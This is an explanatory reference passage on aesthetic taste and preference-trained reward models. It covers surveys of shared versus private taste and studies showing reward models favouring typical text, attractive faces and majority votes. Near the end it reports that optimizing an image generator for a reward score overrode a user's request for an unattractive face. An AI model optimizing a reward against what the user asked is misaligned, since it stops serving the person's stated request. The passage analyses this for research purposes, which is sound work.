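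A rule can be conventional and still help people notice real faults. In GPT-4o's imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, two of the three experts independently objected to comparing slow weeks to an overcooked noodle, and two objected to comparing email subject lines to tarot cards, so they were at least noticing the same things. General readers may have noticed these comparisons too and not minded, or lacked the words to explain what bothered them. Some of the experts' extra care may also have come from their pay, since they earned $75 for every ten judgments of quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour.

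The chord experiment is a small test of whether finer perception changes taste. Musicians were much better than non-musicians at telling similar melodies apart, getting about 44 out of 52 right compared with 35. Among the musicians, scores on this test did not significantly predict a preference for the richer chords, but openness and active interest in music did. With 25 musicians, the experiment could have missed a moderate link, and telling melodies apart is a different skill from hearing what makes a chord interesting.

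A better test for prose would use judges with long experience but different schooling, such as editors who never took a writing course or novelists trained outside the US. If they chose the same passages as the American writing students, shared schooling would be a much less likely explanation for the agreement. If they agreed with each other but preferred different passages from the students, there would be more than one expert taste, and a developer who hired experts from one kind of program would be choosing one of them.

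## Surveys of how much taste is shared, within and across cultures

General readers agree little about AI and human prose, which could reflect stable differences in taste or guesswork. Researchers can separate the two by having people rate each item twice. Their surveys suggest how much of people's taste a single score could capture, even with unlimited data.

### Separating taste from noise

When every person rates every item twice, researchers can split the variation in ratings into parts. Shared taste is the part due to differences between items that people agree on, as when nearly everyone rates one picture higher than another. Private taste is the part due to individual people liking specific items, as when a woman rates a painting higher both times than its popularity and her usual generosity would predict. Another part comes from some people giving higher ratings to everything. Most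 of what remains is noise, which changes from one session to the next.

In 2006 the psychologist Hönekopp proposed a measure called the beholder index, which leaves out the noise:

$$b = \frac{\text{private taste}}{\text{private taste} + \text{shared taste}}$$

The index runs from 0, when all stable variation is shared, to 1, when it is all private. The earlier example of thirty people and three images shows how to calculate it. Each person would repeat their own ratings next week, so there is no noise, and each person's three ratings average 5.33, so nobody is more generous than anyone else.

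| Image | Mean rating | The 20 people's distance from the mean | The 10 people's distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5.67 | +1.33 | −2.67 |
| Medium | 6.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Complex | 4.33 | −1.33 | +2.67 |

Shared taste is the variance of the three means, or their average squared distance from 5.33, which is 0.52. Private taste is the average squared distance of people's ratings from those means, which is 2.37. The index is therefore 2.37 / (2.37 + 0.52), or 0.82. (This treats the thirty people and three images as everyone and everything of interest. With samples, researchers fit a statistical model instead.)

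The index is high even though the twenty people agree with each other perfectly and so do the ten, so a high value could mean either two unanimous camps or a crowd of unrelated tastes. Any bias that all the judges have also counts as shared taste. If everybody overrates vivid pictures at first sight in both rounds of rating, the index will be lower but the ratings will be no more accurate.

### Faces and abstract paintings

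Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Hönekopp's method to art. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 photographs of men's faces from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later. About half of the women rated the pictures by their own taste, and the variance of their ratings divided as follows.

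| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 0.460 | 1.179 |
| Private taste | 1.342 | 0.677 |
| Generous or harsh raters | 0.380 | 0.260 |
| Noise | 0.653 | 0.480 |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |

About three-quarters of these women's stable taste in abstract paintings was private, compared with about a third for faces. Hönekopp also defined a second version of the index, which counts raters' generosity as private taste and gives 0.79 for paintings and 0.44 for faces. The first version is more relevant to a reward learned from choices, because generosity doesn't affect choices.

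The figure for faces is close to Hönekopp's result for women judging men (0.37). Germine and Wilmer ran a much larger online test, with more than 35,000 visitors, and estimated that people's tastes in faces are about half shared and half individual, according to Medical News Today.

The index also depends on which items people see. If the items are all about equally popular, the ratings show little shared taste, so private taste makes up more of the total. Leder and colleagues therefore chose pictures that an earlier group had liked to very different degrees. If the shared variance among their faces had been half as large, with private taste unchanged, the index for faces would have been 0.53 instead of 0.36.

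Annotators usually compare outputs that one or two models produced for the same request, and these may differ much less in general appeal than paintings by many artists do. The index for such pairs could therefore be higher than these surveys suggest. It could also rise as models improve, because once obvious faults become rare, more of the remaining differences will be matters of private taste.

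### Guessing what other people like

Developers could try to get around annotators' private tastes by asking them to choose what a typical user would like. Leder and colleagues did something similar when they asked the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as other people would.

The average guess for each face correlated at 0.98 with how much the first group liked it. For abstract paintings, the correlation was only 0.64. Both sets of averages for the paintings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.92, so random error doesn't explain the shortfall. The women may have misjudged other people's taste, or they may have been thinking of a public whose taste differs from that of psychology students.

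The beholder index for paintings fell from 0.74 to 0.68 under this instruction, but shared taste hardly changed (0.453 against 0.460). Private variation shrank and noise grew. Asking annotators to guess the public's taste might therefore make their answers look more alike without making them much more informative.

### Natural scenes and human artifacts

Agreement may be unusually high for faces, so other researchers have compared more kinds of picture. Chamberlain describes a 2010 experiment by Vessel and Rubin in which people's preferences agreed more for photographs of real scenes (46 percent) than for abstract images (20 percent). Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) then tested five kinds of image in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*. The table shows how closely one person's ratings matched the average of everyone else's. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri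 (2024) recalculated these figures from the published data for *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*.

| Images | Correlation with the others' average |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 |
| Interiors of buildings | 0.40 |
| Exteriors of buildings | 0.38 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

The correlation between two people is lower than these figures, because averaging over a large group removes most private taste and noise. It is roughly the square of the correlation between one person and the average, so it would be about 0.7 for faces and 0.1 for artworks.

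People rated all five kinds of image about equally consistently from one session to the next, so careless rating doesn't explain the low figure for art. In a second task, people pressed keys rapidly to keep their favorite images on the screen. They again agreed most on faces, then landscapes, and little on buildings or art. *Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, describes this task and adds that one person's favorite artwork was probably another's least favorite. That claim goes too far, because a weak positive correlation makes this slightly less likely than it would be by chance.

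Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because these matter to everyone's behavior in similar ways, while buildings and paintings do not. The subject of a picture also seems to matter. Leder and colleagues cite work by Schepman and others in which viewers agreed more about representational paintings than about abstract ones, although both are artifacts. They suggest that a painted landscape reminds everyone of landscapes, while a Jackson Pollock might remind one viewer of an untidy desk and another of an untidy life.

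Upbringing may also influence taste in abstract images. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (2024) reports that environment alone seemed to explain how typical a person's taste in such images was. If so, annotators with a different upbringing might produce a different average.

### Voices

Bruder and colleagues tested whether the contrast between nature and culture also holds for sound. They recorded 22 classically trained Brazilian women performing three melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias. The women also spoke the words, once as if to adults and once as if to a baby. In Frankfurt, 62 listeners rated all 330 recordings twice, usually about a week apart.

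Listeners agreed equally about lullabies and opera, and less about pop. The researchers had predicted the most agreement about lullabies, which exist in all kinds of societies, and the least about opera. The beholder index was 0.61 for lullabies and for opera, 0.74 for pop, 0.75 for speech to adults and 0.59 for speech to babies. Private taste therefore outweighed shared taste in every style, even though everyone hears voices every day.

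Bruder and colleagues suspect that listeners agreed most about baby talk because they all disliked it. That can't be the whole explanation, because disliking every recording equally would not make listeners agree about which speakers were better. Perhaps the listeners shared a dislike of the most exaggerated performances.

Listeners were also quite inconsistent. Their first and second ratings of the voices correlated at 0.49 on average, compared with 0.71 for the abstract paintings in Vienna. A developer who collected one vote per person on these voices would record a good deal of noise along with private taste.

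### Whether training brings agreement

The creative writers in the prose experiment agreed with each other much more than general readers did. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) looked for a similar effect in art. They asked 50 art history students and 50 psychology students to rate abstract works by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter on 14 scales, in two sessions. The art history students scored about three times as high as the psychology students on a test of art knowledge.

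The beholder index for liking was 0.81 among the art historians, 0.91 among the psychologists, and 0.85 among 50 new lay participants when the researchers repeated the study. The art historians' lower index suggests slightly more agreement among experts, but the two lay groups differed from each other by about as much as experts and laypeople did. The art historians agreed less than the psychologists on how active or passive the works seemed (0.94 against 0.61). None of these figures is precise, because the researchers used only three artworks, which they had chosen to be fairly similar.

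The writers may have agreed more than the art historians because they were judging which passage was better written, which they were trained to do. The art historians were saying what they liked, and training in art history doesn't teach people what to like. In Bruder and colleagues' study, listeners with more musical experience did match the group's average more closely for singing (correlations of 0.33 to 0.40), but not for speech. They may have had similar standards or just rated more consistently.

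People agreed much more when describing the artworks than when saying how much they liked them. Across both groups, the index (lower means more agreement) was 0.34 for how warm or cold a work seemed, 0.41 for how happy or sad it seemed, and 0.86 for liking. A single score for everybody might therefore describe how warm a picture looks reasonably well but predict poorly who will like it.

### Reliable averages of divided tastes

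A common check on a set of ratings is to split the raters into two random halves and compare their average ratings. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) did this with OASIS, a public collection of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. They recruited 757 Americans online, each of whom rated the beauty of 225 photographs. The correlation between one person's ratings and another's averaged only about 0.40, even though the correlation between the two halves' averages was 0.976.

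Both figures are correct, because averaging removes private taste as well as noise. If r is the average correlation between two people, the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of n people is

$$\frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.40 and about 95 people in each half, this gives 0.98. If r were only 0.05, the average ratings of two groups of 1,000 people would still correlate at 0.98. A developer who trains two reward models on separate halves of the annotators and gets the same scores has therefore shown that there were enough annotators, but the scores might still match few people's tastes.

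Brielmann and Pelli attribute 19 percent of the variation in beauty ratings to shared taste and 58 percent to personal taste, which would make personal taste three times as important. They calculated these figures by squaring correlations, which probably understates shared taste. Two people's ratings correlate only because of the taste they share, so the correlation of 0.40 between their ratings already estimates the fraction of variation due to shared taste. The paper's own regression supports this higher figure, since each photograph's average rating explained 36 percent of the variation in individual ratings.

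In a follow-up, 59 people rated 45 of the photographs twice, and their two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.88. Shared taste therefore accounts for about 46 percent of the stable variation (0.40 divided by 0.88), which gives a beholder index of about 0.54. The index for these varied photographs falls between those for faces and abstract paintings.

High overall agreement between groups can also hide a specific difference. Men's and women's average ratings correlated at 0.94, but women rated 12 of the 14 photographs of nude couples more than a point higher than men did. A developer who saw only the overall correlation might conclude that the mix of men and women among annotators made no difference.

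### Simple preferences in ten countries

People in one country may agree because they grew up with the same things. To see which preferences hold more widely, Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025) collected 401,403 judgments from 4,835 people in ten countries for *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*. Participants rated how pleasant they found random examples of one of five things: rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colors, two notes played together, or two notes played one after the other. Each judgment took about four seconds.

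The researchers first compared countries' ratings across the whole range of examples. They then looked only at the relation between an example's two parts, such as a rectangle's width relative to its height or the interval between two notes.

| What people rated | Correlation between countries, whole range | Correlation between countries, relation only |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.84 | 0.89 |
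| Curved lines | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Pairs of colors | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Two notes together | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Two notes in turn | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Squares were popular everywhere, and people in every country preferred wide rectangles to tall ones of the same proportions. Preference did not peak at Fechner's golden section in any country. Among South Koreans, preference also peaked at 4:3 and 3:2, common shapes for screens and photographs.

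Participants in most countries liked bluish colors and disliked dark sandy ones, but participants in different countries disagreed about which colors go together. Japanese participants liked straight lines, while French participants liked them less than any other type of line. When two notes were played together, people generally preferred the octave and the perfect fifth and disliked the tritone, an interval that Western listeners tend to find harsh. But Mexican participants did not particularly dislike the tritone, and Indian and Nigerian participants showed only weak preferences between intervals.

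These correlations compare national averages, so the 0.89 correlation for rectangles doesn't mean that individuals agree that well. Thorndike's students, all from one country, disagreed widely about rectangles. Ratings of melodies were unreliable even within each country, so some of the apparent difference between cultures in these ratings may be noise or private taste.

### Shared principles without shared preferences

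*Cross-cultural empirical aesthetics* (Che, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reviews the field and concludes that people in different cultures base their preferences on the same features, including symmetry, complexity, proportion, contour, brightness and contrast. It attributes this to perceptual and valuation processes common to all humans and many other animals.

People can judge by the same features and still like different things. In the experiment with gray patterns, complexity mattered to nearly everyone, but ten people preferred more of it and twenty preferred less. A reward model trained on both groups could identify complexity as important, but neither rewarding nor penalizing it would suit everyone.

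Research on musical harmony shows a similar difference between what people hear and what they like. Lee and colleagues cite a 2016 study by McDermott and others, which found that the Tsimane, an Amazonian people in Bolivia, were indifferent to the dissonance that Western listeners dislike. They also cite later work by McPherson and others suggesting that native Amazonians hear certain pairs of notes as merged, much as other people do. The perception may therefore be universal while the preference depends on the music people grow up with.

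Chamberlain describes comparable results for vision. Where people prefer an object to be placed in a frame depends partly on whether they read left to right or right to left. Associations with objects (red with apples) predict Americans' color preferences better than symbolic associations (red with revolution) do, and the reverse is true for Chinese people. Among the Himba of Namibia, associations with objects didn't predict color preferences at all.

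Cultures sometimes agree about particular items. In *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, Rhodes (2006) reviews evidence that they agree about which faces are attractive. Child and Siroto (1965) found some agreement about art as well, when BaKwele judges in central Africa and American art experts evaluated the same BaKwele masks. But this was agreement between groups, and the OASIS ratings show that two groups can agree strongly even when their members don't. It doesn't follow that one BaKwele judge and one American expert would usually choose the same mask.

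### Who the surveys leave out

Most of these participants were students or people who sign up for research. Leder and colleagues tested only women, nearly all of them young and none of them art experts. Brielmann and Pelli's online sample was more liberal, white, educated and wealthy than Americans overall. Such samples probably make taste look more uniform than it is, since people with similar backgrounds have seen and heard similar things.

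Online surveys in many countries reduce this problem but don't remove it, because participants need a device and an internet connection and have probably seen a lot of global media. Lee and colleagues want to repeat their study in laboratories and in small-scale societies. If researchers hadn't studied the Tsimane, they might have concluded that all humans dislike dissonance.

The choice of pictures can also bias the results. Leder and colleagues used paintings that hardly anyone recognized, and they expect people to agree more about famous ones. Cutting's work on Impressionist paintings supports this, since adults tended to prefer the pictures that books had reproduced more often. Generated pictures are new, so agreement about them is probably closer to the figures for unfamiliar paintings.

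### What one score can lose

Suppose a developer has learned everyone's average liking for every picture perfectly. A person's preference between two pictures is the difference in their average liking plus a private difference. When the private difference is larger and points the other way, the person disagrees with the majority. If both kinds of difference follow bell curves, this happens for a fraction of pairs equal to

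$$\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{b}}{\pi}$$

where b is the beholder index. At an index of 0.36, as for faces, a person disagrees with the majority on 21 percent of pairs. At 0.74, as for abstract paintings, it is 33 percent. Even if all taste were private, the figure would only be 50 percent, so a pooled reward can predict most votes correctly in a field where most taste is private.

Suppose a generator makes ten pictures and shows everyone the one with the highest average liking. With the variances from Vienna, a typical viewer would like the chosen face 1.7 points more than a random one, and the chosen abstract painting 1.0 point more. Showing each viewer their own favorite would raise liking by about 2.1 points for either kind of picture. The shared choice achieves a fraction √(1 − b) of that gain.

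| What people judged | Beholder index | Pairs on which a person disagrees with the majority | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Leder and colleagues) | 0.36 | 21% | 80% |
| Varied photographs (Brielmann and Pelli) | about 0.54 | 26% | 68% |
| Voices (Bruder and colleagues) | 0.59 to 0.75 | 28% to 33% | 64% to 50% |
| Abstract paintings (Leder and colleagues) | 0.74 | 33% | 51% |

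A single reward therefore loses relatively little for faces, and probably for natural landscapes too. It loses about half the possible gain for abstract art, and perhaps as much for buildings. The ranking of these categories is more reliable than the exact numbers, because the studies used different questions and some used more varied items than others.

None of these surveys used poems or stories. The general readers of AI and human prose had an agreement score of 0.08, which is compatible with almost any index. If they had judged the passages again and matched their first choices with a score of 0.8, the index would be about 0.9, and nearly all their stable taste would be private. If that score had been only 0.1, the index would be about 0.2, and most of their disagreement would have been noise.

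## What trained reward models reward

The surveys suggest how well one score could serve everybody if a developer knew each output's average appeal exactly. Real reward models are less accurate because they learn from particular annotators and from whichever answers the developer kept, and they have to score outputs unlike any those annotators saw. Researchers have recently begun testing what the trained models score highly.

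### A bonus for typical text

In the dot-pattern experiments, people liked a typical example best when its category had pleasant associations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for a similar liking for the typical in people's ratings of chatbot answers. In their model, the reward for a text y has two parts (plus some noise):

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

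The first part, r_true, is how well the text does its job. The second depends on the text's probability under a base model, a language model trained on existing text but not yet on people's preferences. Familiar phrases and predictable ideas make a text more probable, so its log-probability serves as a measure of typicality. Typicality has no effect on the reward if α is zero, but if α is positive, the more typical of two equally good texts scores higher.

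To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers with human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that were rated equally correct, and measured how strongly typicality predicted which answer people found more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 when they measured typicality with the base model Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with another base model, GLM 4.5. Both are clearly above zero, with a margin of error of 0.07.

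Training then multiplies the effect. Putting the two-part reward into the earlier formula for a trained generator's probabilities, with a KL weight of w, gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)/w}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/w} = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/w}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/w}$$

(Zhang and colleagues write the KL weight as β, so their exponent is 1 + α/β. In the first section of this reference, β stood for the inverse of the KL weight.)

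When two texts are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so training raises the original odds between them to the power 1 + α/w. Without a typicality bonus, the exponent would be 1 and the odds would not change. Suppose a base model produces one of two equally funny jokes, and 60 percent of the time it produces the more typical one. With α at 0.57, the formula gives the following shares.

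| KL weight | Exponent | Share of the more typical joke |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 94% |

Zhang and colleagues give examples of trained models that repeat themselves similarly. Five requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same pun about a mugging. Requests to name a US state kept producing the same few states, such as California and Texas. Any state is a correct answer, so quality can't explain the repetition. But the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues described would also produce repetition, so the examples alone don't show that annotators' liking for typical text is the cause.

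The table also exaggerates the effect for texts longer than a few words. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the derivation uses the total over all tokens. For a text of n tokens, the exponent should therefore be 1 + α/(nw). For a poem of 100 tokens and a KL weight of 0.1, that is only 1.057, and the more typical of two poems would go from 60 to 61 percent.

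Typical poems can still make unusual ones rare. Suppose a base model writes conventional and strange poems equally often, with the same quality and length, and the average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher for the conventional ones. If α applies directly to that gap, conventional poems get a reward lead of 0.57 × 0.5, or 0.285, and win about 57 percent of votes. After training with a KL weight of 0.1, the generator would write conventional poems about 95 percent of the time. Those poems would still differ from one another, but readers who like strange poems would seldom see any.

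### What else typical answers have in common

Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, more complete or better suited to the person asking. If clear answers also tend to be more probable, raters who cared only about clarity would produce a positive α. Length could have the same effect. Raters may have found longer answers more helpful, and longer answers tend to have a higher average probability per token because the beginning of a text usually makes the rest easier to predict. A fairer test would match pairs for clarity and length as well as correctness.

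HelpSteer also contains answers to general chatbot requests, and predictable wording is often a virtue in instructions or explanations. A reader of poetry might want less of it. Zhang and colleagues also checked other preference datasets, but a positive α across many kinds of request doesn't mean α is positive for every kind or for every reader.

Zhang and colleagues treat the preference for typical answers as a bias that annotators share, citing the psychology of processing fluency. If they are right, the bias starts with the annotators and training amplifies it. But a single α fitted to all raters can't show whether they share the bias. If two-thirds of raters liked typical answers and one-third liked unusual ones just as strongly, the pooled α would still be positive and would hide the minority's preference. Fitting α separately for each rater would distinguish these cases, provided each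 had rated enough answers.

### Answers that divide annotators

Most datasets have too few judgments of each answer to show how much people disagree. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 31,250 judgments on 50 open-ended requests, with 25 judgments per example. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 5 in 18,750 of the judgments and compared two answers to the same request in the other 12,500. The researchers then compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models and other automatic measures.

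The reward models' scores followed the average ratings less closely for answers that divided annotators and for answers that people rated about equally good. Jiang and colleagues suspect that developers train reward models mostly on pairs with a clear winner, so the models learn little about close or contested cases.

Part of the drop may occur because the average ratings of contested answers vary less, which lowers the correlation even if the reward model's errors are no larger. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, answers that get every rating equally often all average about 3. Suppose a reward model's score is the true average plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the true averages also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is 0.71. If their standard deviation is only half a point, the correlation falls to 0.45. Contested answers also have less reliable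 averages, because 25 widely scattered ratings give a less precise mean than 25 similar ones.

If some of the drop is real, the reward models estimate the average human rating poorly, probably because of the choice of training data. This problem is separate from the three faults. Jiang and colleagues compared scores with the average rating, and a model could match that average perfectly and still favor the majority's tastes over a minority's. A poor estimate could still hurt people with unusual tastes. If a model scores one of two equally popular answers 0.1 higher by mistake, training with a KL weight of 0.1 would turn an even split between them into 73 to 27.

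The same paper reports how similar the outputs of current models had become. The researchers asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and mapped the answers by similarity. Most fell into one cluster that compared time to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver. The study didn't determine whether preference training caused this similarity, which could also have come from shared training text or training on other models' outputs.

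Keeping only the top answer can discard answers that most people accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues showed 20 Malaysians three AI answers to a request and asked which were acceptable. Three people judged each of the 107 requests, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79 percent of the requests, at least two of the three answers had majority approval. In one example, the question is when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, so either date can be a reasonable answer.

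The 79 percent figure is less striking than it seems, because participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of requests would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. Chua and colleagues therefore show that people often accept several answers, but not that particular answers had strong support. They didn't train a reward model, but they show a loss that begins with the rule for processing votes, and the people who lose out need not be a minority.

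### Requests for unattractive pictures

A user with unusual taste can sometimes avoid the majority's preference by describing what they want. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Position*, a conference paper that argues against aligning image models to one universal standard of beauty. They had an AI model rewrite 300 ordinary picture captions to ask for qualities that annotators' guidelines usually call bad, such as poor lighting or clashing colors. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite.

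An AI judge, whose decisions agreed well with human ratings, picked the picture that better fitted the rewritten request. Given the same request, HPSv3, a recent reward model for images, scored that picture higher only 38 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. PickScore, an older reward model, did so 85 percent of the time. BLIP, which matches pictures to text and was not trained on preferences, did so 97 percent of the time, so the requests were not too hard for a model to interpret.

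Because the correct answer was nearly always the unattractive picture, the test can't show whether PickScore and BLIP would score the attractive one higher when a request called for it. The evidence against HPSv3 is stronger. In a smaller test with edited faces, it scored an angry face above a happy one only 19 percent of the time when the request described anger, compared with 96 percent for BLIP.

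One possible explanation is that annotators for *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) had to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as how well a picture matched its text. All of them therefore had a reason to reward beauty even when the text didn't ask for it. The resulting preference resembles a shared bias, but it comes from the instructions rather than the annotators' taste. Requests for deliberately ugly pictures were probably also rare in the training data. If so, the reward model had little chance to learn that such a request should change the score.

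Some generators trained on these rewards also became worse at following the requests. About 64 percent of the time, when one version of the image generator Flux, trained partly on an earlier HPS reward model, was asked for unattractive features, its picture matched the request no better than its ordinary picture did. A version of Stable Diffusion trained on PickScore did not do significantly worse than its starting model, which fits PickScore's better performance in the first test. Preference training can evidently make ordinary pictures more attractive without always making a generator ignore requests for ugly ones.

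### Low scores for real art

Guo and colleagues also used HPSv3 to score about 10,000 paintings from an art dataset, each with an AI-written caption. The paintings averaged 5.86. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI pictures often score between 10 and 15. In Ma and colleagues' test of eleven image generators, average scores ranged from 10.55 for the best model down to −0.24 for an old version of Stable Diffusion. The paintings' average would have ranked above only two of the generators.

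The paintings and the generated pictures had different captions, so the averages are not strictly comparable. A low score also doesn't show that annotators dislike *The Scream*. The real pictures in HPSv3's new training data were mostly photographs, and its annotators had probably never compared these paintings with AI pictures, so the paintings' scores are extrapolations. The low scores would be the result of faulty training if people preferred the paintings in a direct comparison. But if most people preferred the AI pictures, the scores would correctly reflect majority taste, even though some people consistently chose the paintings.

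A test with photographs comes closer to separating these possibilities. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs whose makers seemed to have used effects such as blur or film grain on purpose. They used HPSv3 to score each photograph and a clean AI picture of the same subject against a request that called for the effect. The clean pictures still scored 5.9 points higher on average. The researchers had chosen photographs that fitted the request and generated the clean pictures without mentioning the effect, so HPSv3 seems to have failed to use the request rather than fairly reflected people's votes.

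### How contested votes disappear

Guo and colleagues partly blame how HPSv3's annotators and votes were selected. Before starting work, annotators had to judge 20 pairs of pictures that 20 professional artists had already judged, and agree with the artists on at least 16. Such a test can exclude careful people with different taste as well as people who click at random.

If a person has the same chance of agreeing with the artists on every pair, someone who agrees 90 percent of the time would pass the test in 96 percent of attempts. The chance of passing falls to 24 percent at 70 percent agreement and to 5 percent at 60 percent. Ma and colleagues report that the artists themselves reached 80 percent "convergence". If this means that a typical artist gave the group's answer on 80 percent of pairs, more than a third of such artists would fail the test.

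A filter based on agreement with professionals can therefore remove a minority taste even when professionals hold it, because the answer key is already a pooled judgment. An artist who loves harsh, crude pictures has as much trouble matching the key as a member of the public with the same taste, though both may know exactly what they like.

Ma and colleagues then had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair of pictures, and kept pairs with a "confidence" of at least 0.95 for training. This rule clearly favored pairs with lopsided votes, although confidence is not the same as the share of annotators who agreed. One pair on which eight of nine agreed had a confidence of 0.98.

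Dropping contested pairs can make the majority look much larger than it is, even though it removes votes from both sides. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer a simple picture to a complex one, as in the three-image example, and nine random annotators judge each of many such pairs. If a pair needs at least eight matching votes to be kept, about 14 percent of the pairs will survive, and the simple picture will win in more than 99 percent of those, because eight of the nine annotators will very rarely come from the smaller group.

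A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes would give the simple picture a reward lead of about 0.7. Fitted only to the verdicts on pairs that survived filtering, it would give a lead of about 5. Even with a KL weight of 1, a generator that started out making both pictures equally often would make the simple one more than 99 percent of the time if trained on the second model, compared with 67 percent on the first.

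HPSv3's training data, however, was less one-sided than this example. Guo and colleagues write that it included only pairs above the confidence limit, but Ma and colleagues' breakdown shows that the limit applied to 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs. A separate model helped select another 250,000 from an older dataset. Contested tastes could still enter through the remaining 620,000, which came from two other public datasets and from choices by users of the image generator Midjourney.

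Some of the pairs the filter removed were probably close calls. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which describes the older dataset, reports that annotators agreed less when they compared pictures from models of similar quality. Dropping a pair does little harm when nobody cares much which picture wins, but the filter also removes pairs on which people are firmly divided.

Ma and colleagues present higher agreement as a sign of better data, and report that agreement averaged 76.5 percent in their dataset and 59.9 percent in the older one. Clearer instructions and more careful annotators could raise agreement, but so could hiring people who think alike. These figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

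Repeated judgments would help distinguish a minority taste from inconsistent judgment. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts, five for each category, judged paintings and saw some pairs twice. Individual experts' answers matched on 78 to 93 percent of the repeated pairs. The researchers also flagged for review the experts who departed most from the group's ranking. Some of these experts may have had a consistent minority taste, and a review that ignored the repeated pairs would discard the evidence of it.

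### Attractive faces

The rating surveys found unusually high agreement about faces. High agreement means that pooling overrules fewer people, but it also makes a shared bias harder to notice. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether people mistake an attractive face for a better picture.

The researchers told 47 participants that every face in the study was AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by aesthetic preference, and then rated how attractive each face was from 0 to 100. Of the two real photographs in each set, participants in both groups tended to give the higher rank to the one they found more attractive, though this tendency was weaker among those judging fidelity.

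Attractiveness was a legitimate consideration for participants giving their aesthetic preference, but it is not evidence that a photograph is faithful. Among those judging fidelity, the preference for attractive faces therefore looks like a shared bias that starts with the annotators. The evidence is imperfect, though. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have rated a face highly because they had just preferred it. Better lighting could also have made a face look more attractive and the photograph look better.

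To see how much this could affect public rankings, the researchers used the participants' choices to simulate a contest between AI faces and real photographs, scored with Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into points. When the AI faces were more attractive, they led by about 124 points, which corresponds to winning roughly 67 percent of comparisons. Asking about fidelity reduced the lead only from 131 points to 117.

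In the reverse contest, more attractive photographs led less attractive AI faces by only about 12 points. The gap in average attractiveness was also smaller, at 10 points compared with 34 in the first contest. The results therefore support an effect of attractiveness, but they don't show that it alone decides which kind of picture wins.

Mannering and colleagues then edited 100 face photographs to strengthen or weaken one feature at a time and recorded how reward models scored the results. The table shows how closely scores followed edits that made a face more or less attractive and, for comparison, how often each model chose the unattractive picture when a request called for it.

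| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness (Mannering and colleagues) | Chose the requested unattractive picture (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 57% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 71% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76% |

The two columns measure different problems. The face test used a neutral caption, so it shows what a reward model favors when the prompt requests nothing in particular. PickScore strongly favored attractive faces by default, but usually scored the unattractive picture higher when the prompt requested one. HPSv3 did worse on these requests, although attractiveness affected its default scores less.

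ImageReward's annotators were instructed to emphasize fidelity, harmlessness and matching the text, which may explain its lower correlation with attractiveness. That would fit the user study, where asking about fidelity weakened the bias. But the five reward models also differ in design and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions. Two other scoring models that weren't trained on these pairwise preferences showed no comparable correlation with attractiveness, which makes it more likely that the correlation in the reward models came from the annotators' choices.

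Optimizing for such a reward can override what a user asks for. The researchers asked the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted its output in 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the faces' predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87. Few people may want an unattractive face, perhaps a novelist picturing a character, but giving them one wouldn't conflict with anyone else's request.

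### Filtering pictures before training begins

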